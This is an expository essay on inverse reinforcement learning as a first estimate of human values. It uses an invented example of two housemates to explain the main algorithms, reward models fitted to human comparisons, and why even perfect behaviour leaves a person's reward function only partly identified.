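# Inverse reinforcement learning as a first estimate of human values

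## What is inverse reinforcement learning asked to provide, and what does it take for granted?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and a computer searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the computer is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. This can save engineers work. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that writing a reward function by hand often takes a lot of trial and error, while recordings of people doing the task are easier to get.

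Some AI safety researchers have hoped for much more, namely an estimate of what people value that is good enough for a machine to act on. Where people want different things, such estimates could also be used in a vote, a sum or a negotiation. Whether behaviour is enough to produce these estimates depends on several assumptions that are often grouped under the phrase "behaviour reveals values". Separating them requires some vocabulary and an example.

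### Ann's evenings as a decision problem

Ann and Ben are invented housemates. Each evening their flat can be quiet or have guests. On some evenings Ben is away and Ann decides alone.

Researchers usually describe a situation like hers as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Suppose Ann begins each evening either rested or tired; those are the states. Her actions are a quiet evening and guests. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. Here they are trivial, since a quiet evening always leaves her rested for the next one and guests always leave her tired. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every evening she has to wait for it. The reward function says what each action is worth to her in each state:

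| Ann's state | Quiet evening | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 2 | 3 |
| Tired | 0 | −1 |

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "stay in, whatever the state." A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as (rested, quiet), (rested, guests), (tired, quiet). Kang (2026) remarks in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the problem is inverse because demonstrations contain no rewards.

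The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that a person can expect from following it:

V = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

Suppose γ is 0.9 and Ann starts out rested. Staying in every night is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20. Having guests tonight and staying in from then on is worth 3 now, 0 tomorrow while she recovers, and 0.81 × 20 after that, for a total of 19.2. So Ann stays in, although having guests carries the higher reward tonight. An observer who concluded that she enjoys quiet evenings more than company would be wrong. (In this example the advantage of staying in is 2γ − 1, so if Ann discounted more steeply, with γ below one half, she would invite people round.) The observer therefore has to know, or assume, a fair amount about how Ann's choice on one evening affects later evenings before inferring anything about her reward from her choices.

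The words "preference", "utility" and "reward" overlap in everyday use. A preference is only a comparison, as when Ann would rather have one thing than another. A utility function represents her preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. Even if the numbers must also predict her choices among gambles, their scale is not fully determined, because a positive affine transformation (multiplying every number by the same positive factor and adding a constant) changes none of her choices. Reward applies the same idea to each step. Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, thinks the choice between utility and reward makes no material difference, provided that either may depend on the whole history.

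"Value" is the most misleading of these words. In an MDP it means the discounted total above, but in ordinary speech a person's values are things like privacy or friendship. In *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, the AI safety researcher Joel Saarinen (2024) gives the example of someone who values intellectual freedom and so prefers a worse-paid academic job to one in industry. He suggests that the value leads to the preference, but not the other way around. If he is right, we would still have to guess at Ann's values, in the ordinary sense, even if we had a perfect list of her preferences.

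A simpler version of the example is enough to compare Ann with Ben. It leaves out tiredness, so no evening affects the next and only tonight's reward counts. Over twenty evenings each on their own, Ann chose quiet on 15 and guests on 5, while Ben chose quiet on 2 and guests on 18.

### From shopping baskets to machines

The idea that choices reveal preferences is much older than machine learning. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, when theories of consumer demand relied on utility functions that nobody could measure with much confidence. In his theory, known as revealed preference, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. To be consistent, she must not buy the rejected bundle on another occasion when she can afford both. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases meets a somewhat broader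 consistency condition, there is a utility function that the shopper could have been maximising in all of them.

IRL inherits two difficulties from revealed preference theory. First, Afriat's theorem guarantees only that the shopper could have been maximizing some utility function, not that this function is what motivated her. Second, the theory compares purchases made on different days as though her preferences had not changed in between, and critics have objected that it is not irrational for preferences to change.

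Ann also fails the consistency condition, taken strictly, because her choices reveal a preference for quiet on fifteen evenings and the opposite preference on five. Economists dealt with this kind of inconsistency by adding an element of chance to their models. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust used the record of those decisions to estimate the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising. Economists call such models "dynamic discrete choice". *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of course notes that reproduces the core of the estimation, treats that term and "inverse reinforcement learning" as two names for the same thing.

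Kang proves that the two labels belong together, at least for maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used version. When the randomness in the two models has the same scale, they predict the same choices with the same probabilities, but they explain those choices differently. In the economists' model, the chooser always takes the best option, but which option is best depends partly on private circumstances that the observer cannot see. In the machine-learning model, the chooser randomises because the model adds a bonus for spreading choices over several actions. No record of states and actions could show which explanation is right. Ann's five evenings with guests may have been whims, or an old friend may have been in town. The difference hardly matters for predicting her sixth, but it matters a great deal to someone who proposes to correct her mistakes.

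Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the problem into machine learning. The task was to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of its physical surroundings. His motive was partly scientific. Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, and his references include studies of horse gaits and foraging bees. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first methods for solving the problem, which they defined as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior".

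A reward function can be more useful than a copy of the behaviour because it can still apply when circumstances change. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the first Ann, the one who gets tired, moves to a job that starts at noon, so that guests no longer wear her out. A machine that had copied her policy would keep arranging quiet evenings, while one with her reward function would compare 3 with 2 and start sending invitations. In the best-known early success of IRL, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features, then used the resulting reward function to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

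Russell later suggested that machines might observe people and codify their ethical values, so that a household robot would know not to cook the cat without being told. Shah calls the most demanding form of this idea ambitious value learning. Much work on IRL aims at imitation, which at best matches what people already do, whereas ambitious value learning seeks a utility function that captures "what humans care about", so that a more capable system could pursue it better than people manage to. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and the freedom to place a person in any simulated environment, complete with fake memories, to see what they do. Even under these very generous conditions, he expects ambitious value learning to be difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for".

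### Why a bargain needs numbers first

Now both housemates are at home. Ann leans towards quiet and Ben towards guests, so a vote between them would tie, and knowing their preferences doesn't settle whether to have guests.

Adding up their utilities would break the tie, but only if someone can say how much each of them stands to gain. If quiet is worth 1 more than guests to Ann, and guests are worth 2 more than quiet to Ben, the sum is higher for guests. If Ann's figure were 3, the sum would be higher for quiet. A negotiated compromise, such as guests every second Friday, requires more information. Each housemate has to compare it with the best evening, the worst evening, and the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail (perhaps Ben invites people anyway and Ann wears earplugs to bed). Somebody has to supply the utilities of all these outcomes before the procedure can start.

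One could ask people how strong their preferences are, but they are not always good at putting numbers on such things, and Ben may exaggerate if he notices that a larger number gets him more parties. A log of what each person did when left alone looks like better evidence, which makes IRL attractive as a source of first estimates. Errors in those estimates may persist, however. Saarinen discusses a model by Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms in which two people gradually accommodate each other until they agree on how to compare their stakes, and observes that the outcome is sensitive to the estimates of preferences with which they begin.

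### Saarinen's complaint and the reply to it

In his essay, Saarinen mainly looks for ways to learn values without a ground truth, meaning a fixed and correct reward function that exists before anyone tries to infer it. He also criticises "the simplistic view that IRL agents hold about ground truth in human values", namely that the behaviour they observe always displays the values perfectly.

A commenter called Charlie (very probably Charlie Steiner, since the comment recommends his related series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*) objected to that line. He wrote that IRL typically includes a model of error, and gave the standard one, Boltzmann rationality, as his example. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where the rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random,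 and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Such a person mostly does the best thing and occasionally does something terrible, with a probability that falls off exponentially as the action gets worse. Charlie granted that the assumption is still simplistic, only "on a higher level".

The objection seems to describe practice correctly, but the view Saarinen attacked does appear in the literature. Ng and Russell started from optimal behaviour, and in Arora and Doshi's general account from 2018, the observed agent still follows an optimal policy.

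Saarinen accepted the point about Boltzmann rationality but asked whether, even with an error model, the method still assumes an "ultimate" human reward function from which people sometimes diverge, with the error model as one more tool for finding it. A note in his essay had already argued something similar. It said that a learner may accept that its current utility function is imperfect, but must suppose that a perfect one exists, because otherwise nothing would count as feedback on its guesses.

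The argument in that note goes a little too far. An IRL algorithm judges a candidate reward function by how well it predicts the recorded choices, so it can find the best-fitting candidate for Ann whether or not anything in Ann corresponds to it. The ultimate reward function becomes necessary when someone interprets the output as what Ann wants, or calls five of her evenings errors, because an error has to be a departure from something. Saarinen's question therefore remains open, and a better error model does not answer it.

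In the discussion under his post, Shah suggests a less demanding goal, replacing the "true utility function" with whichever function would recommend the best available course of action. Such a function exists if we grant that courses of action can be ranked from better to worse. Another participant found the replacement as obscure as the original, since "best" relies on the same standard that was in doubt.

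### Four assumptions

The exchange between Charlie and Saarinen touches two separate suppositions, and the use of IRL as a first estimate for bargaining needs two more:

1. People choose optimally, or they depart from the optimum in a way that the observer knows.
2. Behaviour of that kind determines the reward function.
3. Each person has one fixed reward function for the observer to find.
4. The estimates for different people share a scale.

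Any of these can fail while the others hold, which is the reason for keeping them apart.

The observer has to know what kind of mistakes Ann makes, not just that she makes them. If she is Boltzmann-rational, a record of 15 to 5 suggests a moderate preference for quiet. But she might be happier with company and keep putting off the phone calls. In that case, an observer using the Boltzmann model would get the sign of her reward wrong. This is a particular problem for the ambitious version of the project because, as Shah argues, a system meant to do better than people do for themselves needs a good model of their mistakes.

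Even if Ann never errs and the observer knows it, the observer could still be unable to work out her reward. Arora and Doshi, who credit Ng and Russell with first noticing the problem, give the extreme example of a reward function that is zero everywhere. It also explains whatever she does, because it makes every choice optimal. More data of the same kind would not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and they trace this observation to Russell's 1998 paper.

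The assumption of a fixed reward can be wrong even if Ann acts perfectly on her preferences at every moment. If her five evenings with guests were the first five of the twenty, and she then lost her taste for company, a single reward function fitted to the whole record would describe a mild preference for quiet that she never had. Saarinen's doubt is more radical, since he questions whether there is any final set of values, but even this modest case shows that fitting a reward function to someone's choices is no evidence that their preferences are stable.

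The question of scale arises only when Ben is considered alongside Ann. His choices favored guests nine to one, while hers favored quiet three to one. He may care more about the question than she does, or he may have no more at stake but act more consistently on what he wants. Both explanations work equally well for predicting each housemate separately. Once someone adds the estimates together, the choice between explanations can decide whether the housemates have guests or a quiet evening.

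*Relatively Rational*, a paper from a machine-learning workshop on models of human feedback, reports that methods for learning from many people commonly assume everyone who supplies judgements is equally rational, which makes their estimates of utility less accurate. The paper proposes estimating each person's reliability along with the utilities. But it does this for people who share the same utilities, and Ann and Ben disagree because theirs differ.

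## How does an algorithm infer a reward function from behaviour?

An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which predicts what a person with a given reward function would do, and a way to search for the reward function that makes those predictions match the observed behaviour. The earliest algorithms modelled a person who never makes mistakes. Most later ones allow for mistakes, and one line of work models a person who knows that a machine is watching and wants it to learn.

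### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Take the Ann who gets tired, and who therefore stays in every evening. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first treated the case in which the observer knows a person's entire policy. Suppose the observer also knows the transition probabilities, and that reward depends only on whether Ann is rested or tired. (This is a real restriction, because it rules out her enjoying company for its own sake.)

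If Ann never errs, a quiet evening must lead somewhere at least as good as guests would. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities for the action she always takes, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state, and let Pₐ be the same table for an alternative action a. The Gradient gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved, which must hold for every alternative:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

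R is the list of rewards, one for each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves unchanged whatever it multiplies. If Ann always takes the same action, the value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next. That is, V = R + γP₁V, and solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ then compares the values of the states her action leads to with the values of those the alternative leads to. The reward of the present state drops out because she collects it whatever she does next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's slides for a robotics course, derives the condition this way.

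For Ann, the condition reduces to a single inequality. Quiet evenings lead to being rested and guests lead to being tired, so being rested must have at least as high a value as being tired. Her next quiet evening leaves her rested whichever state she is in, so the two values differ only in their first term, the reward for the current state. The condition is therefore R(rested) ≥ R(tired).

A reward of 5 for being rested and 1 for being tired passes this test. So do rewards of 5 and 4.99, or zero for both. A reward of zero everywhere passes in any MDP, because it makes the left side of the condition zero.

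Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour by favouring the one under which the observed action beats the next best action by the widest margin. The programmer has to cap the size of the rewards, since otherwise multiplying them all by ten would always widen the margin. A penalty on the total size of the rewards pushes most of them to zero, on the theory that a simpler explanation is better. Linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, finds the answer efficiently.

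With a cap of 1 and a light penalty, the method returns 1 for Ann rested and −1 for Ann tired. With a cap of 10 it returns 10 and −10, and with a heavy enough penalty it returns zero again. The method outputs a single reward function, but the programmer's settings determine the size of the rewards. That hardly matters to someone who wants a robot to behave like Ann, but a mediator who wants to know how much Ann would lose by giving up a quiet evening learns only that she would lose something.

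Observers rarely know an expert's whole policy, so Ng and Russell also gave a version that uses recorded trajectories. It describes each state by features, such as a car's average speed, and treats reward as a weighted sum of them. The algorithm finds weights under which the expert's recorded trajectories score higher than a set of candidate policies. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set, and repeats.

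This reasoning works less well when a person's choices are inconsistent. In the simpler version of the example, where no evening affects the next, if Ann never errs and sometimes chooses quiet and sometimes guests, she must value the two equally. That conclusion would be the same whether she stayed in on 50 evenings out of 100 or on 88.

### Matching the expert without finding the reward

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng found a way to get useful behaviour out of IRL without settling which reward function is right. Their paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, models an expert who is trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features:

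R(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each f(s) is a number describing the state s, and each θ is the weight that the expert puts on it. The observer adds up the features along each demonstration and averages over demonstrations, which gives a list of feature counts, f̃. The learner then looks for behaviour with the same expected counts:

Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃

Here ζ is a path (a sequence of states and actions), P(ζ) is the probability that the learner follows it, and f_ζ is the path's feature count.

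Matching the counts is enough because reward depends on nothing else. Suppose the only features are quiet evenings and evenings with guests, and in a hundred evenings Ann has 88 quiet ones and 12 with guests. A machine that arranges the same numbers of each gets the same reward as Ann, 88θ_quiet + 12θ_guests, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng could therefore show that the learner's policy performs about as well as the expert's, even though the algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

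This trade-off suits an engineer who needs to fly a helicopter, but it is much less suited to weighing Ann's wishes against Ben's. That requires knowing the difference between θ_quiet and θ_guests, and the guarantee holds precisely because it does not depend on that difference.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature counts also leave the behaviour underdetermined. A machine could match Ann's counts by tossing a weighted coin each evening, or by staying silent for eighty-eight days and then partying for twelve. When the expert's behaviour is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies match the counts, and Abbeel and Ng offered no rule for choosing among them.

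### Turning frequencies into strengths

Uneven choices become informative once the behavioural model permits error. When tonight's reward is all that counts, the Boltzmann model puts the probability that Ann stays in at

P(quiet) = exp(βr_quiet) / [exp(βr_quiet) + exp(βr_guests)]

where r_quiet and r_guests are her rewards for the two kinds of evening and β is the rationality coefficient. Write Δ for the difference r_quiet − r_guests. Dividing the probability of quiet by the probability of guests cancels the denominators and leaves

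P(quiet) / P(guests) = exp(βΔ), so that βΔ = ln[P(quiet) / P(guests)]

The observer can estimate the right-hand side by counting. Twenty evenings is a short record, so suppose the observer records a hundred new evenings for each housemate on their own. Ann chooses quiet on 88 of hers, so her βΔ is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Ben chooses guests on 73 of his, so his βΔ is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1, in the opposite direction. With β set to 1 for both, quiet is worth an estimated 2 more than guests to Ann, and guests are worth an estimated 1 more than quiet to Ben.

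For the earlier twenty evenings, the same formula would have given 1.1 for Ann and 2.2 for Ben, which reverses their order. This is because logarithms of odds vary widely when one of the counts is as small as two, not because the formula is wrong.

Setting β to 1 is a convention. Ann's record determines only the product βΔ, so a difference of 1 with β at 2 would explain her evenings equally well. The convention matters once somebody adds her figure to Ben's. Economists face the same choice. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses 1/σ where the Boltzmann model has β. For economists, σ measures how widely the chooser's private circumstances vary. The more they vary, the less any choice reveals about the lasting part of the reward.

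### From one answer to a distribution

Ann's figure of 2 is the best-fitting value, and values close to it fit nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), keep all of the candidates and give each a probability. The observer starts with a prior P(R), which says how plausible each reward function R seemed before the evidence came in, and updates it on the demonstrations D:

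P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ᵢ { exp[βQ*(sᵢ, aᵢ)] / Σ_b exp[βQ*(sᵢ, b)] }

The product runs over every recorded choice of an action aᵢ in a state sᵢ, and the sum runs over all available actions b. If R is the demonstrator's reward function, Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward they can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally from then on. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The demonstrator is again Boltzmann-rational, and weighs each action by its long-run value.

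In the one-evening version of the example, Q* is the reward. If the observer initially considers every value of Δ equally plausible, then after Ann's hundred evenings, 95 per cent of the probability lies between about 1.4 and 2.7. For Ben, the range is about 0.6 to 1.5. After Ann's first twenty evenings, her range would have been 0.2 to 2.3, too wide for the observer to put much weight on the estimate of 1.1.

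A range is more useful to a mediator than a single number because it shows whether another month of observation might change the decision. But it can also make the mediator overconfident. The calculated chance that Ann's figure exceeds Ben's is over 99 per cent only because the observer fixed β at 1 for both of them in advance. A prior over β would have widened the ranges, and observing more evenings of this kind would never have fully narrowed them again.

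### Whole paths instead of single steps

Ziebart and colleagues went back to feature counts and looked for a principled way to choose among the many kinds of behaviour that match them. They took the distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is as evenly spread as the counts allow. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features do not supply. For an MDP in which actions have certain outcomes, the result is

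P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

The product θ·f_ζ is the total reward along the path ζ, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and likelihood rises exponentially with reward. This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

The algorithm finds the weights by repeated correction. It starts with a guess at θ, works out what feature counts a person with those weights would produce, and subtracts them from the observed counts. If the record contains more of a feature than the model predicts, the weight on it goes up. For Ann, let the only feature be a quiet evening. At θ = 0 the model predicts 50 quiet evenings in 100, but the record contains 88. The model predicts 73 at θ = 1 and 88 at θ = 2, where the corrections stop. If each action has a certain outcome, the search can't get stuck on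 weights that are only locally best. For uncertain outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues had to approximate, assuming that chance has little effect on what people choose.

When a person makes several choices in a row, it matters whether the noise applies to each step or to the whole path. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points. The first junction separates one route from the other two, and a later junction separates those two. If a driver chooses at random at each junction, the route that splits off first gets half the traffic and the others get a quarter each, whereas the path model gives each route a third. In the step-by-step model, the policy with the highest reward can even fail to be the most probable one, so an observer using that model may mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference between routes.

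The method returns a single set of weights and a prediction of how often the person will take each path. How far this settles the ambiguity is open to dispute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) sorts IRL methods by what they do with the set of reward functions that fit, and puts maximum entropy among those that pick one arbitrarily and act on it. Bayesian methods average over the set, weighted by the prior, and a more recent group looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across all rewards in the set. Calling the choice arbitrary seems fair when the question is what Ann wants, because the entropy principle determines how likely each path is, given the counts, but gives no reason to believe that the fitted weights are hers.

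### Taxi drivers and Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states (stretches of road) and 900,000 actions (moves from one stretch to the next). They cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and used the other 7,403 for testing.

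Twenty-two features described each route, among them the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Given only the start and end of a test trip, each model had to predict the way the driver went:

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Boltzmann choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% |
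| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The maximum-entropy model did best, and the differences were statistically significant but fairly small. A model that assumes only that drivers like to arrive soon already accounts for 72 per cent of the distance, and learning their other preferences adds six or seven percentage points.

The study is good evidence that the inference works for prediction, but weaker evidence about values, because the only test was whether the model could predict more trips by the same drivers. A cab driver might avoid hard left turns because he finds them stressful, because his passengers complain, or because he learned to drive that way and never thought about it, and all of these would produce the same weight. Ziebart and colleagues also fitted one "collective utility function" to all 25 drivers, which may not describe any of them individually.

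The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of descends directly from this work. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route preference function with 360 million parameters that reflects how travellers weigh traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Nobody can read that many parameters as a list of what travellers care about, as was just about possible with the twenty-two weights.

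Routes are an easy case in one respect, because a driver who dislikes the suggested road can take another. Kang mentions uses where the interpretation matters more. Health economists use doctors' treatment decisions to estimate how doctors weigh risk against benefit, and labour economists use workers' choices between job offers to estimate what they want from a job.

### When the person can teach

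All of these methods assume that Ann acts alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that this is a mistake for machines meant to help people, and proposes a two-player game instead. The human knows the reward function, which depends on a hidden parameter θ. The robot has only a prior over the possible values of θ. On each turn, both see the state of the world, act, see what the other did, and receive the same payoff, which is the human's reward.

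The shared payoff fixes a problem with the simplest version of the idea. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that coffee is rewarding, but it should then try to get coffee for the person, not for itself. In the game, the robot's objective is the human's reward from the start, and the robot learns what that reward is.

The game also makes teaching worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

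Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02, because one of each would bring only 1. Now suppose she is working with a robot that expects people to act as if alone, and that starts out thinking every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If she makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. The best it can do is act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

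In the paper's equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the total value of making one of each, 1 + 50, equals the total value of making only staples, 92(1 − θ). An expert acting in isolation would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that applies ordinary IRL to a person who is teaching will therefore misread her. If her θ is 0.46, for example, the robot will infer that she is indifferent, with a θ of 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to deviate from expert demonstrations in this way.

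They also ran a simulation in which one algorithm demonstrated a route across a grid and another inferred the rewards by maximum-entropy IRL. The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so it gave the learner little information about the rewards elsewhere. The instructive demonstration also passed through a second area of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, instructive demonstrations left the learner with smaller errors on all three of the paper's measures. This shows that teaching would help, but the experiment had no human teachers, so it didn't test whether people teach well.

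A follow-up varied how reliable the learner expected the demonstrator to be, which β represents in the Boltzmann model. The learner did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from the demonstration if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same route.

Cooperative IRL drops the assumption that people act as if nobody were learning from them, but it keeps other simplifying assumptions. The reward parameter is fixed throughout and the person knows it exactly, so Ann cannot be unsure whether she likes parties. The optimal solution also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible in reality. The game also includes only one human, and they leave for later work a robot that maximises the collective utility of a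 group whose members may have competing objectives. Teaching is worthwhile in the two-player game because the robot and the person have exactly the same reward function, but a robot that served both Ann and Ben could not have exactly the same reward function as either of them.

### Comparing answers instead of evenings

Demonstrations are limited because people can often recognise a good performance without being able to give one. The Gradient uses the example of a simulated runner. Few people could specify how its joints should move, though anyone can see whether it is running properly. In such cases researchers ask people to compare performances instead. Developers commonly train language models from human feedback in the same way. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices.

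The usual formula for the probability that the person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers. Replace A with a quiet evening and B with guests, and this is the equation for Ann with β set to 1. The person who compares is in an MDP with a single step and two actions, "pick A" and "pick B". If readers pick A 88 times in 100, the scores that fit best differ by 2. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, just as they might train a robot on a reward function inferred from demonstrations.

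So fitting a reward model is IRL with Boltzmann-rational judges, and it returns a point estimate. The data differ, though, because Ann has to live with the evening she picks, whereas a paid reader judges answers written for somebody else. Developers also rarely collect a hundred verdicts on the same pair, so the reward model, a neural network, has to generalise from pairs with one verdict each, often from different people. A standard reward model fits all these verdicts with one function, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi drivers. When two readers with opposite tastes, like Ann and Ben, judge similar pairs, the model learns a weak preference that may belong to neither of them.

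### Splitting the inference in two

Older algorithms solve the MDP again for every reward function they try, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) avoids this by predicting behaviour and recovering the reward in separate steps, both using the maximum-entropy model.

The first step is a classification problem in which the algorithm learns to predict the action from the state. This gives an estimate of the policy, π(a|s), which is the probability of action a in state s. The logarithm of the policy is already a reward function that explains the data perfectly. For Ann, ln 0.88 is −0.13 and ln 0.12 is −2.12, so the rewards differ by 1.99, which matches the earlier difference of 2 up to rounding. This works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, even if the person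 following it chooses badly.

In a problem with many steps, log π mixes what an action is worth in itself with what it leads to. The second step separates them, and for this it needs an extra constraint:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s, a) = g(s)

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and μ is a set of reference weights on the actions. The researcher fixes the weighted average of the rewards in each state at a chosen value, g(s). The simplest choice puts all the weight on one action and sets its reward to zero, as Rust's bus model did. Regression then estimates the long-run consequences of each action, and a short formula gives the only reward function that satisfies the constraint. In the paper's experiments, this method recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier neural-network method and remained accurate as the number of actions grew.

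Researchers who only want to rank policies can skip the second step if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, because log π then gives the same differences in value between any two policies as the fully recovered reward. They need the constraint to predict what Ann would do after moving to the job that starts at noon, or to interpret her rewards one by one. Usually μ and g come from domain knowledge, so someone has to decide what at least one of Ann's options is worth without evidence from her choices.

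## Would perfect behaviour be enough to identify what a person wants?

Perfect behaviour would not be enough. Suppose Ann behaves exactly as the Boltzmann model says, and the observer knows her β, her discount factor and the consequences of everything she can do. Many different reward functions will still predict her behaviour perfectly, however many evenings the observer watches her. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Cao and colleagues attribute it to the way each choice combines what Ann gets tonight with what she expects to get later from the situation it leaves her in. Her behaviour depends on the total, so it can't show how much comes from each part.

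Much of this ambiguity is harmless until something in Ann's life changes. Then it can lead a machine to arrange the opposite of what she wants.

### Three Anns who behave alike

We can add a third state, ill, to the example in which Ann gets tired. A quiet evening moves her up a step, from ill to tired or from tired to rested, and keeps her rested if she is already there. Guests move her down a step, or keep her ill if she is ill. The "Original" column below gives her rewards, which are unchanged for rested and tired. With γ at 0.9, a quiet evening is the best choice in every state. Always choosing one is worth 20 if she starts rested, 18 if tired and 14.2 if ill.

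Now pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ is called a potential, and the change is called potential shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that potential shaping preserves optimal policies. They also showed that other changes, except positive linear transformations, may not preserve them without further assumptions about the environment.

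| State and action | Next state | Original | Party-lover | Homebody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, quiet | Rested | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rested, guests | Tired | 3 | 12 | −0.8 |
| Tired, quiet | Rested | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Tired, guests | Ill | −1 | 7 | −6.22 |
| Ill, quiet | Tired | −2 | −13 | 0 |
| Ill, guests | Ill | −4 | −6 | −5.42 |

The party-lover column uses potentials of 0, 10 and 20 for rested, tired and ill. The homebody column uses 20, 18 and 14.2, the values of staying in. Three women who want different things make the same choices: one likes company when she has the energy, one prefers guests even when she is ill but hates recovering from their visits, and one never wants anybody round and doesn't mind being ill.

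The proof takes a few lines. Along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because discounting shrinks the last leftover term to zero. (If the problem has an end state, its potential has to be zero.) The total discounted reward of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, whatever Ann does, so the best policy stays the best. Boltzmann-rational behaviour doesn't change either, because each Q*(s, a) falls by Φ(s), which multiplies the numerator and denominator of the choice probability by the same factor.

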